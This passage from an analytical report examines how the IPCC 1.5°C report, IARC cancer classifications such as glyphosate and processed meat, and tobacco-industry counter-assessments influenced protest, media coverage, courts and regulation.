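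*Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) draws on interviews with people who wrote the report to trace how 1.5°C went from an unrealistic political target to a symbol of climate action. The paper argues that the number got its scientific meaning through political negotiation. Governments picked the number and scientists then worked out what it would involve, which reverses the order in the linear model. This doesn't make the findings less sound, but it means the report can't have led governments to adopt the target. It could only affect how seriously they took it afterwards.

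### What the IPCC wrote about 2030 and 2050

The IPCC found that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It also found that 2°C of warming would do more damage than 1.5°C. Coral reefs, for example, would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

The report's other well-known dates come from computer models of how the world could stay within the limit. In pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050 (IPCC, 2018). At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. In the middle half of the pathways, emissions fell by 40 to 60% by 2030 and reached net zero between 2045 and 2055.

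The carbon budget gives a rough idea of where these dates come from. The IPCC estimated that from the start of 2018 people could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. They were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, the total is half of 42 × *T*. If they first stay level for *d* years, the time left for the decline is

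*T* = (580 − 42*d*) / 21, or about 28 − 2*d*

With no delay, the world has about 28 years to reach zero, which it does around 2046. After a five-year delay it has 18 years, and after ten years fewer than 8, so each year of waiting removes two years from the time available. Early cuts matter a great deal on this calculation, but later cuts are still useful because they keep warming lower than it would otherwise be, even if it exceeds 1.5°C.

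### How a pathway became "12 years"

On the day of publication the Guardian ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Pearce and Lindemer (2022), in *Communications*, describe how the newspaper derived this warning from two statements in the report. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the number to the IPCC's estimate that warming would reach 1.5°C in 12 to 34 years. A headline writer could have used 34 with about as much justification. The 45% cut by 2030 made 12 years look like a deadline for action as well.

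Activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement took up the "12 years" slogan, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review presented the 12 years as the IPCC's own warning. Axios' *How the climate debate changed this week* (2018) had already criticised some stories for amounting to "act now or we all die", on the grounds that this was inaccurate and left people unable to act. Some prominent climate scientists criticised the idea of a cliff edge, but the IPCC never issued an official clarification. According to Pearce and Lindemer, the spread of the claim was arguably among the greatest political impacts of any IPCC report.

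### Surveys of the strikers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | Thunberg begins her strike |
| 8 October 2018 | The IPCC publishes its report |
| 31 October 2018 | Extinction Rebellion launches publicly in London |
| 2 November 2018 | People join Thunberg's strike in 19 places in Sweden |
| 15 March 2019 | More than 1.6 million people take part in a global strike |
| 20–27 September 2019 | About 7.6 million people take part in another |

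Thunberg's strike began before the report was published, and the founders of Extinction Rebellion had been organising since the spring of 2018. But the mass protests all came after the report, so it may have helped them grow.

In *Protest for a future*, Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues surveyed demonstrators at the March strike in 13 cities in nine European countries. To stop interviewers from approaching only friendly-looking people, one team member chose demonstrators at set intervals and another gave them a link to an online questionnaire. The teams approached more than 10,000 people and received 1,905 responses. Teenagers were less likely to reply. In Stockholm, 76% of those who answered only a short on-the-spot interview were under 20, compared with 54% of those who completed the questionnaire.

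About 45% of school students said Thunberg had "quite" or "very much" affected their decision to join. More than half had learned of the strike from people they knew, mainly friends and schoolmates, and 38% had never demonstrated before. Among all respondents, 91% wanted to put pressure on politicians, and about 79% thought governments must act on what climate scientists say even if most people are opposed. The comparison across cities gives no figure for how many respondents the IPCC report had influenced. The strikers' respect for scientists is consistent with such an influence, but it could also have come from thirty years of earlier climate science.

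In September, de Moor, Uba and colleagues repeated the survey in 19 cities, including New York, Sydney and Mexico City, and received 3,154 responses (*Protest for a future II*). About 40% of the young people said Thunberg had affected their decision. Her influence had declined since March in the cities surveyed both times, except in Sweden. De Moor and colleagues suggest this was because the strikes were by then well known and had local leaders.

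Neither survey can isolate the report's effect. The researchers questioned only protesters, so they could not compare them with similar people who had stayed at home. Everyone they questioned had lived through the same months, which included a hot summer in Europe, the report and Thunberg's rise to fame. Thunberg also drew on the report when she told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 that, according to the IPCC, less than 12 years remained before people could no longer undo their mistakes. A student who joined because of that speech was responding to both Thunberg and the report. The report probably gave an existing movement a number and an authority to cite, but it is unknown how many people this brought onto the streets.

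### Counts of news stories

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado counts stories that mention climate change. Its *2018 Year End Retrospective* (2018) found that coverage peaked worldwide in October, and attributed this mainly to the 1.5°C report, but also to a hurricane in Florida and typhoons in the Pacific. Newspaper coverage over the whole year was 26% lower than in 2017, although it rose by 22% in Britain and 20% in the United States.

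Coverage also peaked lower than it might have. On the morning after publication, most of the 50 largest American newspapers did not mention the report on their homepages (Media Matters, 2018). By January 2019 coverage was falling in every region except Africa (MeCCO, 2019). It recovered in the spring with the protests. In March it was nearly double the level of a year earlier (MeCCO, 2019), and in April British coverage was up 167%, which MeCCO (2019) attributed mainly to Extinction Rebellion and Thunberg. Fisher, in *Covering Climate Now's innovative model sets a new standard*, found the September strike on the front pages of 36 of the 50 largest American papers when it began.

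This pattern suggests that the report produced a burst of news coverage and the protests produced a longer rise. But the rise may have begun earlier. GDELT Project's *Extinction Rebellion's Rise Coincides With Steadily Increasing Media Coverage Of Climate Change* dates the first increase in online coverage to July 2018, during the heatwaves and before either the report or Thunberg's strike. MeCCO's explanations are also judgements based on reading the stories. Counts can show when coverage rose but not why, because an article that mentions a storm, a strike and the IPCC is counted the same way whatever prompted it.

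### Official uptake

Governments approved the report's summary in October 2018. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most of them wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Decisions at these conferences require consensus, so the four could block the wording. As a compromise, the final text welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, which let the objectors thank the scientists without endorsing their findings.

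The report led to a law most clearly in Britain. In April 2018 the climate minister, Claire Perry, said that the government would ask the Climate Change Committee to review its long-term target once the IPCC had published the report. She sent the request on 15 October, a week after publication. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and in June Parliament made that the legal target, replacing the old target of an 80% cut. The protests cannot have prompted the request, because ministers had planned it before Thunberg's strike. But both the protests and Theresa May's wish to leave a legacy before she stepped down as prime minister in July may have helped the law pass so quickly.

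Cost also mattered, and the committee estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2% of national output in 2050, the same range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target. In the earlier calculation, the 1.5°C report raised the expected loss from waiting, while cheaper technology kept down the cost of acting. Without the report, Britain would probably have tightened its target eventually, but ministers would have had no set occasion to ask for advice in 2018.

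Other governments followed. National net zero targets covered about a sixth of the world economy in mid-2019 and about 90% by the end of 2021. The idea predated the report. The Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals later in the century, and in 2017 Sweden had legislated for net zero by 2045. The report supplied a common date, though some governments chose different ones, including China (2060) and India (2070). A distant target is also easy to announce and, as Bryony Worthington had argued, lets ministers put off action. The United States has since abandoned its target under President Trump.

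The report's figures also reached the treaty talks. At the 2021 Glasgow conference, governments resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit and recognised that meeting it required cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. Their wording was almost exactly the IPCC's, but they presented as a requirement what the modellers had described as pathways.

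In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' legal duties on climate change. The judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the agreed primary goal, citing what governments had decided in Glasgow and later in Dubai. Their opinion is not binding, but lawyers can use it in national courts. The report contributed indirectly, by giving diplomats evidence to defend what had been a secondary aim. The court then relied mainly on what the diplomats had agreed.

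### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, including the geographer Mike Hulme, objected that a deadline could backfire. Governments short of time could try to gain more by letting temperatures pass 1.5°C and promising to bring them down later. They could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Politicians might use an emergency to justify authoritarian measures, or pursue the 1.5°C target and neglect fairness. And if 2030 passed without an obvious catastrophe, people might stop believing climate scientists. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly.

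An earlier climate deadline had already been missed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that the essential targets had not been met by that date.

In a personal blog post, *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, Dierickx (2019) replied that climate negotiations and protest movements are already built around a temperature target, and that the objections are mostly about things that "could" happen. This reply has some merit. A temperature limit and a rate of emissions imply a date whether or not anyone announces it. The British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in May 2019 gave ministers no new powers, so it offers little support for the fear of authoritarian rule.

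The evidence on fatalism is mixed. Of the seven emotions that de Moor and colleagues asked about, hopelessness was the least common, although about a third of the strikers felt it strongly. Hope that policy could address climate change had generally declined since March. People who had given up would have been less likely to attend a protest, so a survey of strikers undercounts them.

The ozone treaty and the British carbon budgets suggest that deadlines can work when they require a particular body to decide something by a particular date, which the "twelve years" deadline did not do.

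### Warming and the target in 2026

2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, at about 1.55°C, and 2025 was slightly cooler. The Paris limit refers to the average over decades, so one hot year does not breach it. Human activity has caused about 1.4°C of warming and is adding more than a quarter of a degree each decade. At that pace the long-term average will pass 1.5°C around 2030, at the early end of the IPCC's range.

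Fossil emissions are roughly 15% higher than in 2010, so carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about half in four years to reach the 2030 milestone. Few experts expect this. Only 6% of the senior IPCC authors who replied to a Guardian survey in 2024 thought the world would limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2024). The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that national pledges would lead to warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried them out in full.

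UN officials now talk of keeping the overshoot small and short, one of the extensions that Asayama and colleagues foresaw. This approach also makes the target harder to explain. Researchers quoted in the New Statesman warn that calling a breach inevitable could encourage fatalism or support for risky remedies such as geoengineering, while playing down the danger could make people complacent.

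## Regulators given similar evidence: the cancer classifications of IARC

Some laws attach consequences to a finding by IARC, whereas no law obliged governments to act on the IPCC's pathways to 1.5°C. When an IARC working group classifies a chemical as a carcinogen, California generally has to put the chemical on a public list, and businesses there may have to warn their customers. Elsewhere the same finding is only advice. In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. European and American regulators reviewed much of the same evidence and judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer.

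### From three kinds of evidence to one group

A working group judges studies of people, studies of laboratory animals, and evidence on mechanisms, such as whether an agent damages DNA. IARC calls the human evidence "sufficient" if the experts can rule out chance, bias and other causes with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but they cannot rule those out, and "inadequate" if the studies are too few, too weak or too inconsistent. Animal evidence is normally sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence counts for more if it comes from exposed people or human cells. The table gives the main combinations of evidence under the 2019 rules.

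| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker | 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A, probably carcinogenic |
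| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Anything weaker | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |

IARC puts most other agents in Group 3, "not classifiable". It can also put an agent in Group 2A because the agent closely resembles known carcinogens, or lower one to Group 3 if it causes tumours in animals only by a mechanism that does not operate in humans. In July 2026 IARC's database listed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in 2A, 329 in 2B and 498 in Group 3. Group 3 often means that nobody has done the necessary research, and is not a finding of safety.

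The rules in the table don't take into account how many cancers an agent causes. Unlike the IPCC's likelihood terms, "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. In the earlier calculation of when a government should act, a classification helps estimate *p*, the probability that the harm is real, but not *L*, its size.

### Processed meat and tobacco

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking. The working group considered more than 800 studies and concluded that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, according to the announcement carried by UICC, an international union of cancer organisations. The 1964 committee estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The table applies both figures to groups of 100 people, assuming that 5 would get colorectal cancer without the meat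 and 1 would get lung cancer without smoking. These assumed rates are roughly realistic for rich countries.

| | Processed meat, 50 g a day | Average smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.18 | 9 to 10 |
| Cases per 100 people not exposed | 5 | 1 |
| Cases per 100 people exposed | 5.9 | 9 to 10 |
| Extra cases | 0.9 | 8 to 9 |

Smoking also causes many other cancers. IARC cited estimates at the time that attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, and about a million to tobacco. Kurt Straif, who ran the classification programme, told Euronews (2015) that the risk from meat was "not as strong as from tobacco".

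Many people still thought that agents in the same group were equally dangerous. English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, blamed some of the confusion and hostility on the 18% figure, which means little to readers who do not know the starting risk. In *Some clarifications on red meat and cancer*, published by Science in the net, the scientist who coordinated the working group's epidemiologists complained that journalists did not always read press releases to the end. Cancer Research UK (2015) supported the finding but advised only heavy eaters of red and processed meat to think about cutting down.

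After IARC classified red and processed meat, health authorities still had to decide how much is too much. Many national dietary guidelines recommend limits, but in September 2026 the World Health Organization was still preparing its own recommendation, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026).

### Why the regulators disagreed on glyphosate

The glyphosate working group had 17 members from 11 countries. They found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in people, and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC over WHO agency’s controversial glyphosate-cancer finding* (2018). That combination leads to Group 2A. If they had judged the human evidence inadequate, they could have put glyphosate in Group 2B.

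In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" in a draft assessment in 2017.

The common explanation for the disagreement, that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk, is only partly right. EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, as was that of the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemicals without regard to exposure and in 2017 declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. The explanation works better for a joint WHO and UN food agency panel on pesticide residues. In 2016 the panel found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk, which is compatible with IARC's finding.

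Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions on the genotoxicity of glyphosate-based herbicides?*, compared the studies that the two bodies used on damage to genes. He found three differences:

- The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned, 99% of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found some.
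- The EPA looked mainly at pure glyphosate. IARC also considered the weedkillers people actually spray, which contain other chemicals.
- The EPA concentrated on what the general public eats. IARC also considered farm workers and others with higher exposures.

Reviewers can get opposite impressions just by choosing different studies. At Benbrook's rates, about 18% of the results will be positive if a reviewer reads three company studies for every published one, compared with about 53% if that ratio is reversed. Benbrook had a stake in the dispute, since he had been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup.

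The EPA replied that its evidence was more complete, with 15 acceptable animal cancer studies to IARC's 8. Manufacturers' studies follow standard protocols, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds damage than one that does not. IARC argues that outsiders cannot check studies that are not public. Its current rules let companies submit unpublished work through regulators, provided they make enough of it public for experts to judge its quality and look for selective reporting. Both positions are reasonable, but neither shows whether the company studies or the published ones are more accurate.

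IARC and the EPA also interpreted the same studies differently. In a 1983 mouse experiment, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 males given no glyphosate, 0 of 49 on a low dose, 1 of 50 on a middle dose and 3 of 50 on the highest. Chance alone would produce a rising trend at least this strong across the four groups about three times in a hundred, and IARC counted the trend as evidence. But chance would produce the difference between the highest-dose group and the group given none about one time in three. The EPA concluded that glyphosate had not caused the tumours, and it generally gave less weight to tumours at very high doses.

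Later human studies have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. A study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators, published after IARC's meeting, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis combined those data with results from five other studies and estimated a 41% higher risk of the disease among the most exposed people.

Jasanoff's theory predicted that regulators from different legal traditions would draw different conclusions from the same science. Here, European and American regulators agreed with each other and disagreed with IARC. The regulators shared a legal process in which the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, so rules about which studies are admissible probably mattered more than national tradition. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those rules, because IARC and the regulators also addressed different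 questions and considered different studies and exposures.

The American position has since become less settled. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's cancer finding, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The EPA's review of glyphosate was still open in September 2026, when the agency announced a scientific partnership on the chemical with the federal health department (HHS (2026)). In November researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released three analyses of existing studies. The analyses found strong evidence of cancer in animals and less consistent evidence in people, with some links to blood cancers, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). The centre, which campaigns against pesticides, argues that the NIH and the EPA had the same evidence and disagreed mainly because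 their methods differed, but the EPA had also relied on unpublished company studies.

### California's list

California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires the state to list chemicals that cause cancer. The law incorporates IARC's findings, so officials did not need to judge glyphosate themselves. They announced in September 2015 that they would list it. Monsanto sued, arguing that the state had handed its authority to a foreign body. The company lost, and glyphosate went on the list in July 2017.

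Businesses must normally start warning people about a chemical a year after it is listed. For glyphosate, California exempted exposures below 1,100 micrograms a day, about a sixtieth of the EPA's daily limit for a 70-kilogram adult. California thereby added the judgement about exposure that IARC leaves out. But a federal judge blocked the warnings in February 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the state could not force companies to print a claim that most regulators rejected. Glyphosate stayed on the list, but the state could not enforce the warning requirement, which is the main legal consequence of listing.

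### Juries, settlements and the Supreme Court

The classification had a larger effect in the courts, where it had no automatic legal force. Within months, people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma began suing Monsanto for failing to warn them.

| Plaintiff | Jury's award | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Dewayne Johnson, 2018 | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Edwin Hardeman, 2019 | $80 million | $25 million |
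| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, 2019 | $2.06 billion | $87 million |
| John Durnell, 2023 | $1.25 million | Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2026 |

In June 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto two years earlier, announced settlements of up to $10.9 billion. It later removed glyphosate from its American products for home gardeners, citing the lawsuits rather than safety.

The federal judge who oversaw many of these cases ruled in 2018 that IARC's hazard finding was not enough, because plaintiffs had to show that glyphosate could cause cancer at the exposures people actually had. Plaintiffs brought their own experts, and jurors also saw company documents, including some about reviews that Monsanto had commissioned. Still, because the EPA sided with Monsanto, lawyers would have had much less to base a case on without IARC's finding, and they would probably have filed far fewer suits.

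On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, holding that federal pesticide law bars state claims that would require a cancer warning the EPA has not ordered (Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026)). Lower courts had disagreed on this (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared pesticide labels with medical devices, for which federal approval already overrode additional state requirements (FindLaw). Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch dissented.

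The court ruled that the EPA's judgement determines what the label must say about cancer, but did not decide whether glyphosate causes it. Thousands of lawsuits were pending at the time (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026)). The ruling removes the claim that had made IARC's finding expensive for Bayer, although plaintiffs can still try others, such as defective design. If the EPA changed its assessment, federal law would work against the company. SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026) reports that campaigners and some researchers expect the NIH analyses to increase pressure on the agency to do so.

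### Renewal in Europe

European law bans most pesticides that the EU itself classifies as known or presumed human carcinogens. The rule is stricter than California's, but it depends on the European Chemicals Agency's process, not on IARC's. The agency declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 and again in 2022, so the ban never applied to it.

IARC's finding could therefore have an effect only through politics. More than a million people signed a petition for a ban. Governments had been expected to renew the approval for up to fifteen years, but in 2017 they agreed on only five. In 2023 they could not reach the required majority for or against another renewal, and the European Commission extended the approval to December 2033. The petition also led to a law that makes companies' safety studies public early in the approval process, so IARC's experts should be able to use more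 of them.

### Aspartame: two verdicts on one day

On 14 July 2023 IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B), based on limited evidence that it causes liver cancer. On the same day a joint WHO and UN food agency committee on additives kept the acceptable daily intake of aspartame at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 milligrams for someone weighing 70 kilograms. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit.

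The two panels answered different questions and published their answers together. But news of IARC's finding had leaked two weeks earlier, so in the meantime the public had heard about the hazard but not what the other panel had concluded about dose. The American food regulator disagreed with IARC's reading of the studies, but no long legal fight followed. One reason is that California automatically lists agents in Group 2B only if the animal evidence is sufficient, and for aspartame it was not. WHO and IARC have since agreed on a standard procedure for communicating about the classifications, according to IARC's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2026).

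### Sunbeds

Regulators took up IARC's 2009 decision on sunbeds with much less dispute. A working group moved sunbeds to Group 1 that July, after research found about a 75% higher risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in people who started using them before 30. Brazil banned cosmetic sunbeds in November, citing IARC. A 2010 act barred under-18s from using them in England and Wales, and every Australian state had banned commercial sunbeds by the start of 2016. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration tightened its controls in 2014 and required a warning against use by minors.

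The tanning industry objected, but it was small, and people can do without a cosmetic tan, so regulators had little to lose by acting. No major regulator had declared sunbeds safe, and the studies covered ordinary customers, so regulators did not have to guess the effects of real exposures. Some of these measures might have come without IARC's classification. Scotland had legislated on under-18s in 2008. In Australia, Clare Oliver, a 26-year-old who had campaigned against sunbeds, died of melanoma in 2007, and her death had already led to restrictions. Brazil offers the best evidence of IARC's influence, because its regulator acted within four months and cited the classification as a reason.

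### American pressure on IARC

The lawsuits also made IARC a political target. A committee of the US House of Representatives withheld IARC's funding in 2018 because of its glyphosate finding. After the United States left the WHO in early 2026, the NIH began cutting ties with IARC, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026). Two American institutes had supported the classification programme, one since 1982 and the other since 1992, and IARC now lists both grants as ending in 2026.

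The United States had not left IARC itself by May 2026. Its delegates still attended the governing council that month and argued about how to divide the dues among members (IARC, *Minutes of the Second Meeting*, 2026). In February it owed about €4.5 million, including €1.7 million for 2026, which was about 6.6% of the total due from all members that year (IARC, *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States*, 2026).

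On 8 June the US State Department and health department accused IARC of blurring "the line between hazard and true risk" (IANS's *US says American agencies should lead health risk decisions* (2026)). IARC's rules explicitly distinguish the two, although the reaction to its classification of processed meat suggests that many readers miss the distinction. Five months later, researchers at the NIH, which is part of the same health department, published findings on glyphosate close to IARC's.

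### When the law acts on a label

An automatic rule saves time and makes it harder for officials to stall. California announced its listing of glyphosate six months after IARC's decision, while the WHO has spent more than a decade without settling on an amount of processed meat. But a hazard finding doesn't account for the level of exposure, so a law that turns it directly into a warning treats a trace of glyphosate in breakfast cereal like a day spent spraying it, unless someone adds a threshold. Such a law also gives companies a reason to attack the experts, because their finding determines the outcome.

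Where no rule requires action on a classification, its effect depends on whether someone finds it useful. Regulators acted on sunbeds because it was easy, and lawyers used the glyphosate finding because it helped them persuade juries. These effects are hard to predict and may not match the danger. Glyphosate litigation has cost the manufacturer billions of dollars, although scientists still dispute the risk. The evidence on processed meat is stronger, but its classification has led mainly to dietary advice.

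A milder automatic consequence might avoid some of both problems. A government could require its regulator to publish an assessment of real exposures within, say, a year of any new classification in Group 1 or 2A. IARC's experts would still decide only whether there is a hazard, and the regulator would have to explain publicly any decision not to act.

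## Industry documents and court findings: rival panels and counter-assessments

A counter-assessment is a rival review, usually commissioned by an interested party, that disputes an official one. Within months of IARC's decision on glyphosate, Monsanto had a consulting firm assemble an expert panel to dispute it, a method American cigarette makers had worked out sixty years earlier. Lawsuits have since forced several sponsors to release internal documents, so researchers can often compare what the sponsors published with what they wrote privately.

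A counter-assessment can succeed without convincing anyone that the official panel is wrong. In the earlier calculation, a government facing a cost of 40 and a loss of 100 acts once it puts the probability of harm above 0.4. Suppose the official report supports a probability of 0.6 and the rival report 0.1. If the government gives the rival a weight of *w* and the official report the rest, its estimate is

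0.6 − 0.5*w*

The estimate falls below 0.4 once *w* exceeds 0.4, so a government can decide to wait even if it trusts the official panel more than its rival.

### The cigarette makers' method

An industry that sets up a rival panel starts by choosing its experts. In December 1953, after studies of patients and experiments on mice had linked smoking with cancer, the heads of the major cigarette companies met and agreed on a common strategy with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, according to CDC, and announced it the next month in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", promised research led by scientists with no stake in the industry. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society.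 He already believed that cancer was largely hereditary, so the companies did not need to influence his views.

The next step is to narrow the question. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, mostly funded research on the biology of cancer and on causes other than smoking. It eventually gave more than a thousand scientists about $280 million in total. Much of the research was sound, but it seldom tested how cigarettes affected people.

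A sponsor can also narrow a question by redefining its terms. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used company documents to trace a study that found less tobacco smoke in workplaces than in homes. The companies wanted figures to use against federal limits on smoking at work. The study counted a workplace as "smoking" even if people could smoke only in a separate area, which lowered the average exposure for that group. When Barnes and colleagues regrouped the data, they found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers.

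Sponsors then demand a higher standard of proof. Some critics of the lung cancer studies would accept only a randomised trial, or evidence that smoking was uniquely linked to the disease. Such a trial would have been unethical, and the uniqueness test, like Koch's postulates, was ill-suited to chronic disease. Little responded to the 1964 report by saying that nobody knew whether the suspected factors were causes "in any real sense", as LeMaistre and colleagues record, but he did not say what evidence would satisfy him.

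The sponsor publishes its counter-assessment in a form that resembles the original assessment. In April 1954 the committee sent more than 170,000 doctors a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which quoted 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer. A busy doctor would have had trouble telling it from an ordinary summary of medical opinion.

Finally, allies cite the work as a second opinion, or as a reason to wait for one. In December 1963, a month before the Surgeon General's committee reported, the American Medical Association voted to start its own research programme on tobacco. Cigarette companies then gave it $10 million for the programme, and eventually about $18 million in total. The programme's scientific chairman was Maurice Seevers, who had persuaded the Surgeon General's committee not to call nicotine addictive. In February 1964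 the association told the FTC that warnings were unnecessary because the dangers of smoking were already common knowledge, even though it was starting a long programme to investigate them. The programme gave the industry more time, but its final report, in 1978, largely supported the committee's 1964 findings.

The cigarette companies' private papers are the best evidence that the companies did not believe their own case. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer at Brown and Williamson, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and assumed that the Surgeon General's committee would link cigarettes to lung cancer. He hoped the industry could prove that smoke contained no cause of disease, but thought "the odds are greatly against success in that effort".

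In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler reviewed thousands of such documents after a nine-month trial. She found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and that the research council had been part of the scheme. Industry lawyers, rather than the council's scientific advisers, chose its "special projects", partly to produce expert witnesses for lawsuits. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009. The ruling established what the companies knew and intended, but not how many people smoked or how many laws failed because of the deception.

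The method did not always work. Hill and Knowlton had organised a public attack on the London physicians' report of 1962, but for several weeks after the American report came out, the companies made almost no attempt to refute it. LeMaistre and colleagues think the companies were trying to keep the story out of the news. The industry had also been able to veto members of the committee, which made it harder to attack them as biased. The FTC went ahead with its warning rule.

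### 106 reviews of passive smoking

By the 1980s the argument had moved to passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California wanted to know why reviews of the same research disagreed. For a 1998 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association, they collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

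| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| No known affiliation | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The odds that an affiliated review would find no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, compared with 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the other reviews. The odds ratio was therefore about 94. After adjusting for each review's quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero put it at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. None of those other factors predicted the conclusion. The interval is so wide because only two affiliated reviews concluded otherwise. If four had, the unadjusted ratio would have been about 44.

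Affiliated authors found no harm in 94% of their reviews and other authors in 13%. Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times, which is the ratio of the odds. This made scientists look more divided than they were. Across all the reviews, 37% found no harm, nearly three times the share among authors without known ties. Most readers could not have corrected for this, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

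Barnes and Bero's study shows that the industry's reviews were a poor guide to what other scientists thought. This is true whether the industry's money changed its reviewers' minds or went to people who already had doubts, and the study does not prove which happened. It also cannot show which side was right about passive smoking. Ten reviews without known industry ties also found no harm, though some of their authors may have had ties that Barnes and Bero missed.

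### The attack on the 1995 IPCC report

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of American oil, coal, car and manufacturing companies, first tried to discredit an assessment rather than replace it. In 1996 it accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". Its main target was Benjamin Santer, who had led the writing of the chapter that supported the finding of a "discernible human influence" on climate. Santer had revised the chapter after governments met in Madrid in November 1995, and the coalition said he had removed passages about uncertainty to suit the governments. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who had earlier directed medical research funding for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*.

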